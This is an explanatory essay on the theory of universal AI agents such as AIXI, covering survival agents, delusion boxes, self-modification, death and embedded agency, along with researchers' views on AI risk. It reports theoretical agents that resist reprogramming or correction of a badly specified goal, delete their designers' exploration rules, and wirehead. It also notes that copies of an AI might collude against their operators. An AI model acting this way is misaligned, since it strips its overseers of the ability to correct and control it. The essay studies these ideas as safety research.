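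Ring and Orseau called agents mortal if a change to their code could stop them from optimising their utility. Orseau thought designers should take this possibility seriously. He told Muehlhauser that future AI systems would probably face a huge number of attempts to crack and modify them, and that source code is even easier to tamper with than a human brain.

To study mortality by itself, Ring and Orseau defined the survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original program c₀:

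u(h) = 1 if c = c₀, and 0 otherwise

Like the reinforcement learner, the survival agent gives equal weight to each of the next m steps. It benefits from learning about the world, because knowledge helps it avoid danger, but in some environments it will stop exploring (Statement 5). In Ring and Orseau's example, action 1 is always safe, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent is confident enough that the world works like this, it will never choose action 0 again, so it will not find out if action 0 later becomes harmless or even necessary.

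For example, suppose the agent is 99% sure that it will lose one step of existence if it takes action 0. It assigns 1% probability to a world where action 0 is safe and reveals a threat that would otherwise delete it for 50 steps. Trying action 0 has an expected loss of 0.99 steps and an expected gain of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 steps, so the agent doesn't try it. If action 1 provides no evidence about action 0, the agent will make the same calculation at every later step. It could lose its program to a threat that trying action 0 once would have revealed. The argument uses the same technique as Orseau's earlier proof that AIXI can stop exploring.

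The survival agent usually has no use for a delusion box, because false observations could hide threats to its code. The exception is an environment that overwrites agents that don't use the box.

### When a reward maximiser only wants to survive

Statement 6 says that an optimal reinforcement learner with a delusion box behaves exactly like an optimal survival agent, under the following conditions:

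- Both agents already know the true environment and look equally far ahead.
- The program can only be the original one or a simpleton. The simpleton always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to output 0, which includes a reward of 0.
- The agent can falsify its reward without losing any information, because the rest of its observation has room for everything the inner environment returns, including the true reward.

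The optimal reinforcement learner sets the box to show a reward of 1, so it receives 1 while its original program is running and 0 once the simpleton has replaced it. Its reward now measures whether its program has survived, as the survival agent's utility function does. The reward lags by one step, so the two agents could disagree about the last step of their horizon. A cleaning robot of this kind would no longer have a reason to keep the floor clean, unless a dirty floor might lead somebody to reprogram it.

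Ring and Orseau thought the result had a more general meaning and that a learning agent should eventually behave in the same way. But the restriction to two programs matters. Suppose engineers could replace the robot's program with a third one that also keeps the reward at 1. The survival agent would resist, but the reinforcement learner would have no reason to, because its utility depends on the reward in its history and not on which program collects it. In general, a reward maximiser protects its code only as far as its reward depends on the code. It would still resist engineers who want a robot that cleans floors, because their new program would turn the delusion box off and lower its reward.

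The goal-seeker has a harder problem, because it has to replace its observations to benefit from the box but may need real observations to survive. Ring and Orseau thought it would either pursue its goal in the real world or find a safe state and then use the box. They suggested that it could reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. If pursuing the real goal were dangerous, it might prefer the box.

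For the prediction-seeker, they imagined a different simpleton, which lets real observations through the box unchanged. A complex world would then cause many prediction errors, so the agent has a reason to stay in control and keep the box showing something predictable. But then the agent can't see anything that might overwrite it, and it risks a prediction error whenever it looks at the world.

In Statement 7, Ring and Orseau claimed that the knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. They argued this with a simpler relative, an agent that scores 1 whenever an observation surprises it. They assumed that a modified agent would see only predictable zeros, so this agent has to keep its program intact. But staying intact doesn't guarantee surprises, so it also has to look for them. They expected the threat of death to make the knowledge-seeking agent more timid without changing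 its goal.

### Judging the future by the present goal

Schmidhuber, Omohundro and Hibbard gave reasons to think that an agent will protect its utility function. One can just as easily imagine an agent that sets its utility to the maximum. Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that either can happen, depending on how the agent calculates the value of its plans.

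Their example is a chess program that plays through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. They consider three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions even if it changes that policy.
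- A realistic agent scores the future with its present utility function and correctly predicts how its modified self will act.

Suppose the program plays one game per step, a win is worth 1, and it wins 60% of its games. If it changed its utility function, it would have no reason to play well and would win only 1% of them. The discount factor is 0.9, so the weights of all future games add up to 10. The old policy would still play the game in progress.

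| Agent | Value of keeping the utility function | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.69 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, because its new utility function will give every game a score of 1. The ignorant agent sees no difference and might make the change by accident. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the present game and 0.01 from each later one, for a total of 0.6 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.69, so it keeps its current utility function.

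Everitt and colleagues proved general versions of all three results. For a hedonistic agent, the constant utility function is always optimal. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. If a realistic agent begins with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. Omohundro's argument therefore holds for an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goal. If either condition fails, the agent may perform arbitrarily badly.

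The theorem about realistic agents also improves on Hibbard's proposition, which depends heavily on the assumption that an agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Even an ignorant agent that followed this rule would leave itself alone, because it never sees a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues let a realistic agent break ties in any way, and it still makes only harmless changes. It could, for instance, rewrite its code to run faster, so designers don't have to write a utility function that penalizes every self-modification.

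Their result still assumes that the environment responds the same way whatever the agent does to itself. The Simpleton Gambit breaks this assumption by rewarding the agent for modifying itself. A realistic agent would foresee the reward and accept, because the change is good according to its present utility function. Foresight protects an agent only from changes that are bad by that measure.

The theorem also doesn't cover an agent changing its evidence. A realistic chess program whose utility is its reward won't change its utility function to a constant 1, but it might reprogram the chessboard to report a win. Everitt and colleagues distinguished changing the utility function from changing the evidence and used "wireheading" only for the latter, which they addressed with value reinforcement learning.

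Many existing learning methods don't meet the conditions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* points out that model-free agents don't evaluate future scenarios with their current utility function. Off-policy agents such as Q-learners don't predict how modifying themselves would affect their later behaviour. A Q-learner estimates an action's value by assuming it will make the best choices afterwards. If it damages the part of its program that makes choices, that assumption is false, and it has made the ignorant agent's mistake. The review adds that a learned utility function might favour self-modification.

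A realistic agent also needs to know which of its actions will change it. Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent had this knowledge, and listed learning it as an important next step. Besides the obvious case of a command that edits code, their examples include a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. To foresee the damage, the agent needs an accurate picture of its hardware as well as its code.

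The theorem also assumes that the agent begins with a perfect policy. An imperfect agent might approve a rewrite that leaves its successor 1% worse at its job. If each successor makes a similar mistake, the hundredth will be about 37% as good as the original.

Even an agent that works as intended protects a utility function that its designers may regret. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that a realistic agent would resist attempts to correct a badly specified goal. It might also delete any exploration rule its designers had added. If a robot has to act at random on 1% of its steps, and each random action lowers its utility by 0.5 on average, deleting the rule gains it 5 units over 1,000 steps. The robot loses whatever it might have learned from those actions, but it expects that knowledge to be worth less than 5 units.

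A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function, so it would also switch off any value learning that worked by changing that function. Dewey's value learner has no such motive, because its average over the candidate utility functions is itself a single utility function that never changes.

### Death and the reward scale

An agent can foresee the end of its rewards without access to its own code. Orseau told Muehlhauser that even an agent whose mind lies outside the environment can predict that a falling anvil will destroy its sensors and limbs. But the standard model had no definition of death until 2016, when Martin, Everitt and Hutter derived one from the mathematics of AIXI in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

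Some programs in the universal prior stop printing observations, so the probabilities it assigns to the next observation can sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. A dead agent sees nothing, does nothing and collects no further reward. They proved that a reward maximiser therefore treats death exactly like a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0. The agent can take death into account when planning without an explicit concept of it.

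Because death is worth 0, the choice of reward scale can determine whether an agent tries to survive. Normally, adding the same number to every reward changes nothing, because it raises the value of every plan equally. But suppose an agent that knows its environment expects a reward of 0.6 at every step while it lives. It will avoid dying. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −0.4 a step while death is still worth 0, so the agent will kill itself as soon as it can.

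Martin and colleagues proved that when no reward is negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids an action that means certain death if another action has a positive expected reward. When all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. The result depends on leaving death undefined. If the designers included an explicit death state, subtracting 1 from every reward, including that state's, would not change the agent's behaviour.

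They tentatively suggest using this as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards might do useful work while it was too weak to destroy itself, then destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. Nobody would have to write a rule for when it should stop. They admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too. If it knew of no safe way to destroy itself, it might provoke people into destroying it, and designing a safe way would be hard.

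AIXI also has difficulty learning about death because it never observes its own. Suppose it considers two identical-looking worlds equally probable. In the risky one it has a 10% chance of dying at each step, and in the safe one it can't die. If it survives 20 steps, the probability it gives to the risky world falls to about 11%, so it estimates its chance of dying at the next step as about 1%. If it is in the risky world, the true chance is still 10%.

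Martin and colleagues proved that in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, approaches zero. Surviving danger lowers this estimate. AIXI can still expect actions it hasn't taken to be fatal. If it has always stayed away from a cliff, for example, it has no new evidence about jumping, so it can continue to expect the fall to kill it.

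The same effect would weaken the proposed safety mechanism. If a suicidal AIXI repeatedly tried a method with a 10% chance of success and survived, it would become more and more confident that the method didn't work. It would then have a reason to try something more drastic.

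## Agents that are part of their environment

AIXI can predict that its rewards may stop, but it cannot consider that an accident might change how it thinks. In Hutter's model, the agent's reasoning happens outside the world it acts on. Orseau and Ring compared this separation to dualism, the view that the mind is not part of the physical world. In two 2012 papers, they moved the agent into its environment piece by piece.

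### Reasoning outside the world

AIXI treats programs as possible worlds, and nothing in these programs can affect how it chooses its actions. When AIXI evaluates a plan, it therefore assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, whatever has happened to the computer that runs it.

Suppose a robot that approximates AIXI can take a short route to a reward of 10 or a longer route to a reward of 8. The short route passes through a strong magnetic field that will scramble the robot's processor, after which the robot will act at random and find the reward only one time in ten. The expected reward of the short route is therefore 1. The robot expects 10 because it assumes it will still choose well after crossing the field, so it takes the short route.

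*Embedded Agency* calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" and says they have to be larger than the world they reason about. AIXI considers every computable world, none of which could contain AIXI itself.

### When the environment can change memories

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment rewrite the agent's memory but not its code. At every step the environment returns a complete history, which the agent accepts as its memory. The memory is true if the environment only ever adds the latest action and observation, and forged otherwise.

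An agent can catch some forged memories by recalculating what it would have done at each remembered step. If it remembers doing something else, the memory is false. But an environment can easily forge memories that pass this check. Suppose that every ten steps, it deletes the last five from the agent's memory and changes the last observation that remains. Every remembered action still follows from the observations before it, so the check finds nothing. After 1,000 steps, the environment has made 100 such changes, and the agent remembers only about 500 steps.

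A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argued that an environment could still deceive a reinforcement learner or a prediction-seeker forever. In some worlds, both agents settle into a routine that a program can predict. The environment could show such an agent only zeros until its routine was predictable, compute what the agent would have done if shown only ones, and replace its memory with that history. It could then switch the agent between the two histories at every step.

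The knowledge-seeking agent is harder to fool because its behaviour never becomes predictable. If it did, two worlds could differ only in the results of an action the agent never takes, and it would never discover which one it was in. That would contradict Orseau's theorem about how well it learns. Orseau and Ring concluded that an environment could deceive this agent only a finite number of times, but they had not ruled out that some simple transformation of the agent's history could get around this limit.

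They proved that in some environments every deterministic agent fails. In their example, the environment sets the agent's memory to the same state after each of the first two steps and records the action at step 2. From then on, if the agent repeats the recorded action, the environment gives a reward of 0 and resets the memory to that same state. Any other action gets a reward of 1. A deterministic agent always does the same thing with the same memory, so it repeats the recorded action and gets 0 forever. An agent that chooses at random between two actions gets 0.5 on average, and with ten actions it gets 0.9. The paper gives this average as one divided by the number of actions, which is correct only for two, but the theorem still holds.

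Randomness helps here because nothing else can differ between two steps with identical memories. An ordinary software random-number generator would not be enough if it kept its state in the memory that the environment resets, so the agent would need a physical source of randomness.

An agent that knows its memory may be false faces a further problem. To choose an action, it has to predict what it will do next. But its next self won't remember this step, and will have to consider every past that could have produced its memory, including the choice the agent is making now. Orseau and Ring broke this circle by treating all action sequences of the same length as equally likely. The probability of a memory m is then

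ρ*(m) = Σ w(q) · γₜ / (Γ · |A|^t)

The sum covers every environment q, every step t and every sequence of t actions after which q would produce m. Here w(q) is the prior weight of q, |A| is the number of possible actions, γₜ is the weight of step t, and Γ is the total of the step weights.

Suppose an agent with two possible actions finds that its memory is a string of 20 ones. A world that adds a one at every step would produce this memory after any of the 2^20 possible action sequences, but a world that copies the agent's actions into its memory would produce it after only one. If both worlds have the same prior weight, the agent should consider the first about a million times more probable. Orseau and Ring did not insist on this way of assigning probabilities, and thought there might be no perfect one.

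### Moving the whole agent into the world

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring first moved both the agent's code and its memory into the environment, though an infinitely fast machine outside the environment still ran the code. At each step the agent proposed its next program, and the environment determined which program it got. Such an agent can predict that engineers will give it new sensors or more efficient code, which AIXI cannot do even in principle. However, no reinforcement learner can be best in every environment in this framework, because for every program there is an environment that gives that program a reward of 0 forever and every other program a reward of 1.

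They then removed the outside machine, so that the environment computes the agent, as the physical world computes any real program. Separate actions and observations disappear from the mathematics, because both are changes in the same memory. What remains is a sequence of states π₁, π₂ and so on, where π₁ is the program that the designers write and πₜ is what it has become at step t. The value of the sequence so far is

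V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over all possible states πₜ

In words, it is the average, over every state that may come next, of that state's weighted utility plus the value of whatever follows. The best agent is then

π* = the program π₁ of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁)

In AIXI's recursion, the agent chooses the best action at every step, but in Orseau and Ring's equation the only choice is the initial program, which the designers choose. The world then runs by its own laws. Orseau and Ring wrote that the equation "precisely represents the goal" of people trying to build artificial general intelligence.

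They illustrated it with the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The designers fill in a square of cells, perhaps 100 by 100, or 10,000 bits. Part of the square holds a pattern called the agent's "heart", and utility is 1 at every step while the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may hit the heart and destroy it. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and the agent may have to learn to avoid gliders.

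This is the survival agent's goal in a new setting, but the goal need not appear anywhere in the square. Once the grid starts running, nothing marks the agent's boundary, and the heart may move away from the cells where it began.

An agent inside the grid takes time to think. Suppose a glider will arrive at step 10, and each of the first 100 steps counts equally. One design can calculate a perfect defence but needs 50 steps, so its heart survives for only 10 steps. Another makes a rough move after 5 steps that works 70% of the time, so its heart survives for 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73 steps on average. If the first design ran on an infinitely fast machine outside the grid, its heart would survive all 100 steps.

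An embedded agent that predicts the effects of its own calculations has to include those calculations in the prediction. Orseau and Ring avoided this problem by ranking programs from outside. The best program handles self-reference as well as its world requires, but the equation doesn't specify how, which is legitimate in a definition but doesn't help an engineer who has to write the program. Orseau and Ring also admitted that they knew far too little about ρ, which in practice stands for our universe.

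### The dropped anvil

In 2014 Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that AIXI might see no harm in dropping an anvil on its own head, because it cannot consider the hypothesis that its reasoning depends on what is inside its head.

Orseau had answered part of this when he told Muehlhauser that AIXI can predict the loss of its sensors and limbs. He considered the traditional framework fairly safe as long as the brain cannot break, age, overheat or take drugs. But an anvil that damages the processor but leaves the body working is as much of a problem as the magnetic field.

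Bensinger considered several repairs. Engineers could let AIXI scan its own circuits. It would learn to predict the readings but would treat the circuits as another object whose behaviour happens to match its choices. Engineers could also punish it whenever it approached a cliff. A good learner would notice that the punishments come from people pressing a button, and would expect the cliff to be harmless when nobody was there to press it.

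Defenders of AIXI replied that it could find a machine whose outputs always matched its own and experiment on that machine. If AIXI altered a wire and the robot's arm then did something AIXI had not chosen, it could learn to avoid causing such faults. This is a good reply for damage that AIXI has already experienced and survived. But AIXI would still assume that its future choices did not depend on the machine, so it would have no reason to protect its circuits from a new kind of damage.

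A self-destructive AIXI could do a lot of harm before it broke, because an agent can misunderstand its own hardware and still understand people and reward buttons very well. Others were too optimistic in thinking that it would merely waste its builders' money.

Nate Soares, also at MIRI, used a game to show that AIXI can do badly because it can't modify itself. A robot called Rob has goods worth $1, and another called Omega has goods worth $100. Omega will trade only if it can look at eight slots in Rob's memory and see a simple program that forces Rob to hand over its goods. A short fixed program can get Omega's goods. AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, never does, however often it plays, because it controls only the slot for its next action and can't rewrite the others.

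AIXItl's designers could connect its output to its own code. Soares replied that the result would no longer be AIXItl, and that nobody could say much about what it would do after the first rewrite. One reader suggested a compromise in which AIXItl writes temporary programs and a protected backup restores it afterwards. This might win the game, but only because the designers had foreseen the need.

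In a more realistic game, Rob and Omega earn 2 each if both cooperate. Rob could earn 3 by exploiting Omega, but finding out how takes so much computing that it heats Rob's hardware. Omega refuses to cooperate when it detects heat, which leaves both with 1. A sensible player would avoid the heavy computing and earn 2. AIXItl searches a vast number of programs before every action, even the simplest, so it always heats its hardware and earns 1. Such games may be rare, but they show that AIXItl is not the best possible agent of its size once it has a physical body.

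### Trusting a successor

Soares and his colleague Benja Fallenstein preferred Orseau and Ring's framework for studying self-modification because it treats a future version of the agent as another part of the world. The agent can't assume that its successor will behave well, and Fallenstein and Soares showed how hard this is for an agent to prove.

Their agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component may suggest another action a, with a proof that after the observation o

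EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default)

where EU is expected utility. The agent takes the suggested action only if the proof is valid.

Suppose the suggestion is to build a successor with the same design. A human designer would call this safe, because the successor acts only on proofs, and what it proves is true. To reason in the same way, the agent needs a principle of trust that covers every statement φ:

If my successor can prove φ, then φ is true.

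The principle fails if the agent and its successor use the same axioms. If φ is "0 = 1", the principle implies that the axioms are consistent, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. An agent that uses the standard axioms of mathematics therefore cannot approve even an obviously safe successor in this way. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. If the designers add the principle as an extra axiom, the system becomes inconsistent and can prove anything, including that the default is the worst possible action.

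Too much trust in a successor also causes a problem that can be described without formal logic. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a good argument that a later version will. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The Löbian obstacle prevents it, because an agent that can't trust its successor presses the button at once.

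They described two partial solutions. In the first, the agent can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms, but if it starts with seven extra layers of axioms and loses one at each rewrite, it can rewrite itself only seven times. For the second, Fallenstein had found an endless series of systems, each able to trust the next about a limited class of statements, such as the statement that, at every step t, the AI has not yet destroyed the world. These systems allow endless rewrites if the environment is computable, but they still considered the general problem open.

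The obstacle also affects Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which has to prove that rewriting itself is better than staying as it is. The machine can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept a faulty proof and adopt the best possible policy by chance. The machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

Fallenstein and Soares acknowledged that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expected similar problems in systems that don't use proofs. They pointed to a probabilistic system that procrastinated in almost the same way.

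### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

One obvious way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions as well as its observations. Researchers usually assumed that this would fail. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter investigated this assumption. Their agent, joint AIXI, treats its whole history, including its actions, as the output of one unknown program. Hutter had suggested this approach in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* but not pursued it.

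The change makes the agent's actions evidence about the world. After a history h and an action a, the probability of a program ν is

w(ν | ha) = w(ν) · ν(ha) / ξ(ha)

where w(ν) is its prior weight, ν(ha) is the probability it gave to that history and action, and ξ(ha) is the weighted sum of this probability over all programs. Suppose two programs are equally probable, and one gives a 90% chance that the agent will press the left lever while the other gives 10%. If the agent presses left, the probability of the first program rises to 0.9. For AIXI it would stay at 0.5, because AIXI's programs don't predict actions.

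Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI in one of the simplest possible worlds, where every observation copies the action before it. AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, but they proved that joint AIXI fails to learn it for some sequence of actions. However long that sequence continues, joint AIXI keeps making forecasts that give the correct observation a probability clearly below 1.

The proof adapts a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, in which an adversary uses the predictor's forecasts to choose bits that mislead it. No program could generate the resulting sequence. Wyeth and Hutter assumed an adversary because joint AIXI's real choices come from a process outside the class of programs it considers, so it is hard to guarantee anything about them. But joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never choose the misleading ones. The theorem rules out a general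 guarantee, but it doesn't show that the agent would fail in practice.

Rescaling the universal prior's probabilities for the next observation so that they add up to 1 removes the failure. For example, if the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, dividing each by their sum gives 0.56 and 0.44. With this correction, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic world that keeps producing observations, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Whether this extends to random worlds is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. They also don't know whether the agent would act well, even when it predicts well.

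They were not convinced that Orseau and Ring's framework was a useful theory of intelligence. It seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it makes very few assumptions. Orseau had already heard similar complaints in 2013. He told Muehlhauser that the new framework could describe a stone, but so could the old one, since a stone is an agent that ignores its inputs and never changes its output. He attributed any difficulty in working with the framework to the real world.

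This argument defends the equation as a description of the problem, but a theory of intelligence should also help explain how an intelligent agent works. AIXI's equation does this by describing an agent that weighs simple explanations and plans ahead. Orseau and Ring's equation picks out the best program without describing what that program does.

### Agents inside their own hypotheses

Wyeth and Hutter preferred an approach that Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor had developed at MIRI in 2015. It gives AIXI and the worlds it considers access to a reflective oracle. This imaginary device answers whether a program will print 1 with a probability greater than p, even if the program itself consults the oracle. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 0.5, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle avoids a contradiction by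 answering at random, which makes the probability exactly 0.5.

Reflective AIXI belongs to the class of worlds it considers, and it can reason about other agents like itself. A program can also approximate it with guesses that keep improving. No one has shown this for AIXI without allowing a margin of error.

Kusum (2026) proved in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that a reflective predictor learns the copying rule even against an adversary. The proof constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and repeats the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. Programs can use the oracle to look up those forecasts, so the predictor already considers this hypothesis and can't do much worse than it. If the rule and a fixed overhead take 100 bits to describe, the predictor will miss by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average. The result also covers random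 rules, the case that remains open for the ordinary predictor.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also predicts its own behaviour. It estimates how well each available action would turn out if it then behaved as it predicts, and takes the best one. This avoids a search through long plans. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), compare this method to human planning, because people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow. The original proof that Self-AIXI approaches optimal behaviour needed strong assumptions about its forecasts, but Kim and Lee have since proved a version without them.

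Self-AIXI still separates its beliefs about itself from those about the world. Meulemans and colleagues combine them in agents that consider whole universes containing the agent itself. Suppose two identical agents each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator 0. A conventional agent treats the other's choice as independent of its own, so it defects, and both earn 1. An embedded agent that recognises its copy expects the copy to choose as it does, so it compares earning 2 with earning 1 and cooperates. The universal prior supports this reasoning because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Such cooperation could be useful, but it could also help copies of an AI work together against their operators.

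AIXI Labs still lists as an open question how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve. Wyeth and Hutter had found the same gap in reflective AIXI. Because reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, it is unclear how it would treat a chance to make itself more intelligent.

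## What the theorists thought of the danger, and how their work was received

These researchers shared a method but disagreed about how dangerous AI might be. Hibbard wanted voters and governments to control powerful machines. Dewey worked for institutes that studied threats to human survival. Hutter predicted that people would lose control of AI but declined to discuss whether that would be bad. Shane Legg thought AI might wipe out humanity, and co-founded a company to develop the technology. Orseau mostly wanted to find out how general intelligence could work.

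### Hutter on losing control

Hutter gave his fullest account in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers's article about a technological singularity, in which self-accelerating technology transforms the world. Hutter found one argument for a singularity especially compelling. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and machines take over the research once they match people. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, when the speed would become infinite. Hutter thought that physics would rule out infinite speed but still allow an enormous change.

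Hutter was less sure that faster machines would also be more intelligent. No machine can score higher than AIXI on the Legg–Hutter measure, and whether progress towards that limit looks like an explosion depends on the scale. Suppose perfect chess has an intelligence I of 1, and a program improves from 0.99 to 0.999. The gain is tiny on this scale, but on the scale 1/(1 − I) the program goes from 100 to 1,000. Hutter found the original scale more plausible, but added that a tiny advantage might still decide who survives.

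He wrote that people could choose the goals of the first machines, but "ultimately we will lose control". Machines would build other machines, and those that sought computing resources would gain more resources and spread. If 1% of a population sought resources and doubled in number every month while the rest stayed constant, the resource-seekers would make up 91% of it after ten months.

This argument doesn't depend on wireheading or a badly written utility function. It is also a problem for Hibbard and Dewey, because a machine that keeps a good goal can still be outnumbered by machines with worse ones. But the argument assumes a society of many free competitors. Hutter acknowledged that a single machine or a tightly governed society could turn out very differently, but he set those cases aside.

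He also considered what would happen to people who stayed outside this society of machines. If the machines only made a fixed amount of matter compute faster, people could watch from a safe distance, though they would soon understand nothing of what they saw. If the machines kept turning more matter into computers, people would have to compete with them for resources and could probably only flee, and eventually the expansion would be too fast to escape.

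Hutter described all this calmly, perhaps partly because he believed that a scanned human mind running on a computer would still be the same conscious person, so people could join the machines. He also expected individual lives to lose value once they could be copied cheaply, and remarked that governments would stop paying his salary when a digital copy could do his research almost for free. He thought the most likely way to avoid a singularity was a decision not to build such machines, though he did not think that decision very likely.

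He called the question of whether these futures were desirable "clearly beyond the scope of this article", partly because people might have little choice in the matter. This is a large omission, because the paper predicts the loss of human control. His later warning with Cohen was much more direct.

### Legg's fears before and after DeepMind

Legg was openly worried about the danger before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He ended a London talk on 31 October 2009 with what he called the Halloween Scenario, which David Wood described in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009). Legg assumed that by the early 2020s researchers would have powerful learning algorithms for deep neural networks and a fairly good understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would build brain-like AI, and the most promising would get supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop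 machine, but nobody would yet have a practical theory of how to make such AI safe.

He was wrong about the brain-like designs, since the leading systems of the 2020s grew out of language models. But deep learning on very large computers did advance faster than the theory of how to make it safe.

In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He said the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction within about a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that nobody had a good estimate. He considered AI the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He also feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might be panicking in secret and starting an arms race.

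Another of Legg's answers suggests why he would try to build such a machine despite these fears. Asked whether researchers should make AI provably safe before solving general intelligence, he called it a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers didn't yet agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so he expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky". His doubt about how far theory could go is a serious one because he had helped to define intelligence mathematically. However, researchers can learn a lot from weak systems without racing to build strong ones, and Legg's own fear of an arms race is a good reason to do the first without the second.

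When Google bought DeepMind for $400 million, DeepMind required it to set up an AI ethics board, according to *Superintelligence FAQ*. Legg went on to lead DeepMind's technical safety team for general AI. According to a 2023 TIME profile, he would raise the risks with job applicants to see how they reacted. He put the chance that he and others would solve the problem of making powerful AI behave as intended by 2028 at 70%, and still put the chance of human-level AI by then at 50%. Legg was optimistic about a solution, but his forecasts left room for a large risk. If the two outcomes were independent, which they probably aren't, there would be a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% chance of having human-level AI by 2028 without a solution.

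Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that containing a very capable system was "probably not a winning strategy". He wanted AI to reason through ethical decisions step by step: list the options, predict their consequences and judge each one by its values. Patel objected that people usually worry about which consequences the machine cares about, not whether it can predict them. Legg replied that people would also have to tell the system which values to follow. Careful reasoning doesn't give a machine the right values, a gap that Powell had pointed out to Hibbard in 2006.

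Legg's forecast has barely changed since. According to The Decoder, he now gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, which he defines as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He also co-wrote a 145-page Google DeepMind safety paper that warned of severe harm from general AI. Fortune (2025) noted that the paper did not explain specifically how such AI might cause human extinction.

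### Orseau's theory and Dewey's strategy

Orseau wanted to build a practical theory of artificial general intelligence. He told Muehlhauser that approximating AIXI was a very plausible route to a real system, though doing it efficiently would take several new ideas. He also thought researchers in other fields could develop thinking machines if they wanted to. Saying "let's get bold", he suggested recurrent deep neural networks as one possibility.

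In his interview with Muehlhauser, who ran an institute founded on the fear of dangerous AI, Orseau talked about agents that delude themselves, lose their memories or are attacked by hackers. A builder would want to solve these problems even if the machine posed no danger to anyone. Orseau did not discuss whether AI might threaten humanity.

Dewey moved from the Singularity Institute to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a paper on long-term strategy, Dewey considered what would happen if every advanced AI project carried some risk of a rapid, uncontrollable increase in the machine's abilities. If the risk is 1% per project, the chance of surviving 100 projects is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The danger remains even after one team builds a safe machine, because other teams may be unwilling or unable to do the same.

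Dewey thought four kinds of strategy might end the danger: international coordination, an AI that acted independently to prevent disaster, a human project that used AI to do so, or some other decisive technological advantage. He proposed the value learner as a way for one machine to acquire good goals, and in the strategy paper he discussed what to do if many other machines lacked them.

### Prizes and the Oxford meeting

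The community around the annual conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) admired this work. In 2011 Orseau and Ring won the Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize for their papers on the delusion box and self-modification, and at the 2012 conference they won a best-idea award named after the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

The 2012 conference took place in Oxford in December, alongside a Future of Humanity Institute meeting on the impacts of general AI, so people trying to build general AI and people worried about it were in the same place for a few days. Orseau and Ring presented their two papers on embedded agents. Hibbard presented his proposal for exploring simulated futures and *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, which won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best AGI safety paper.

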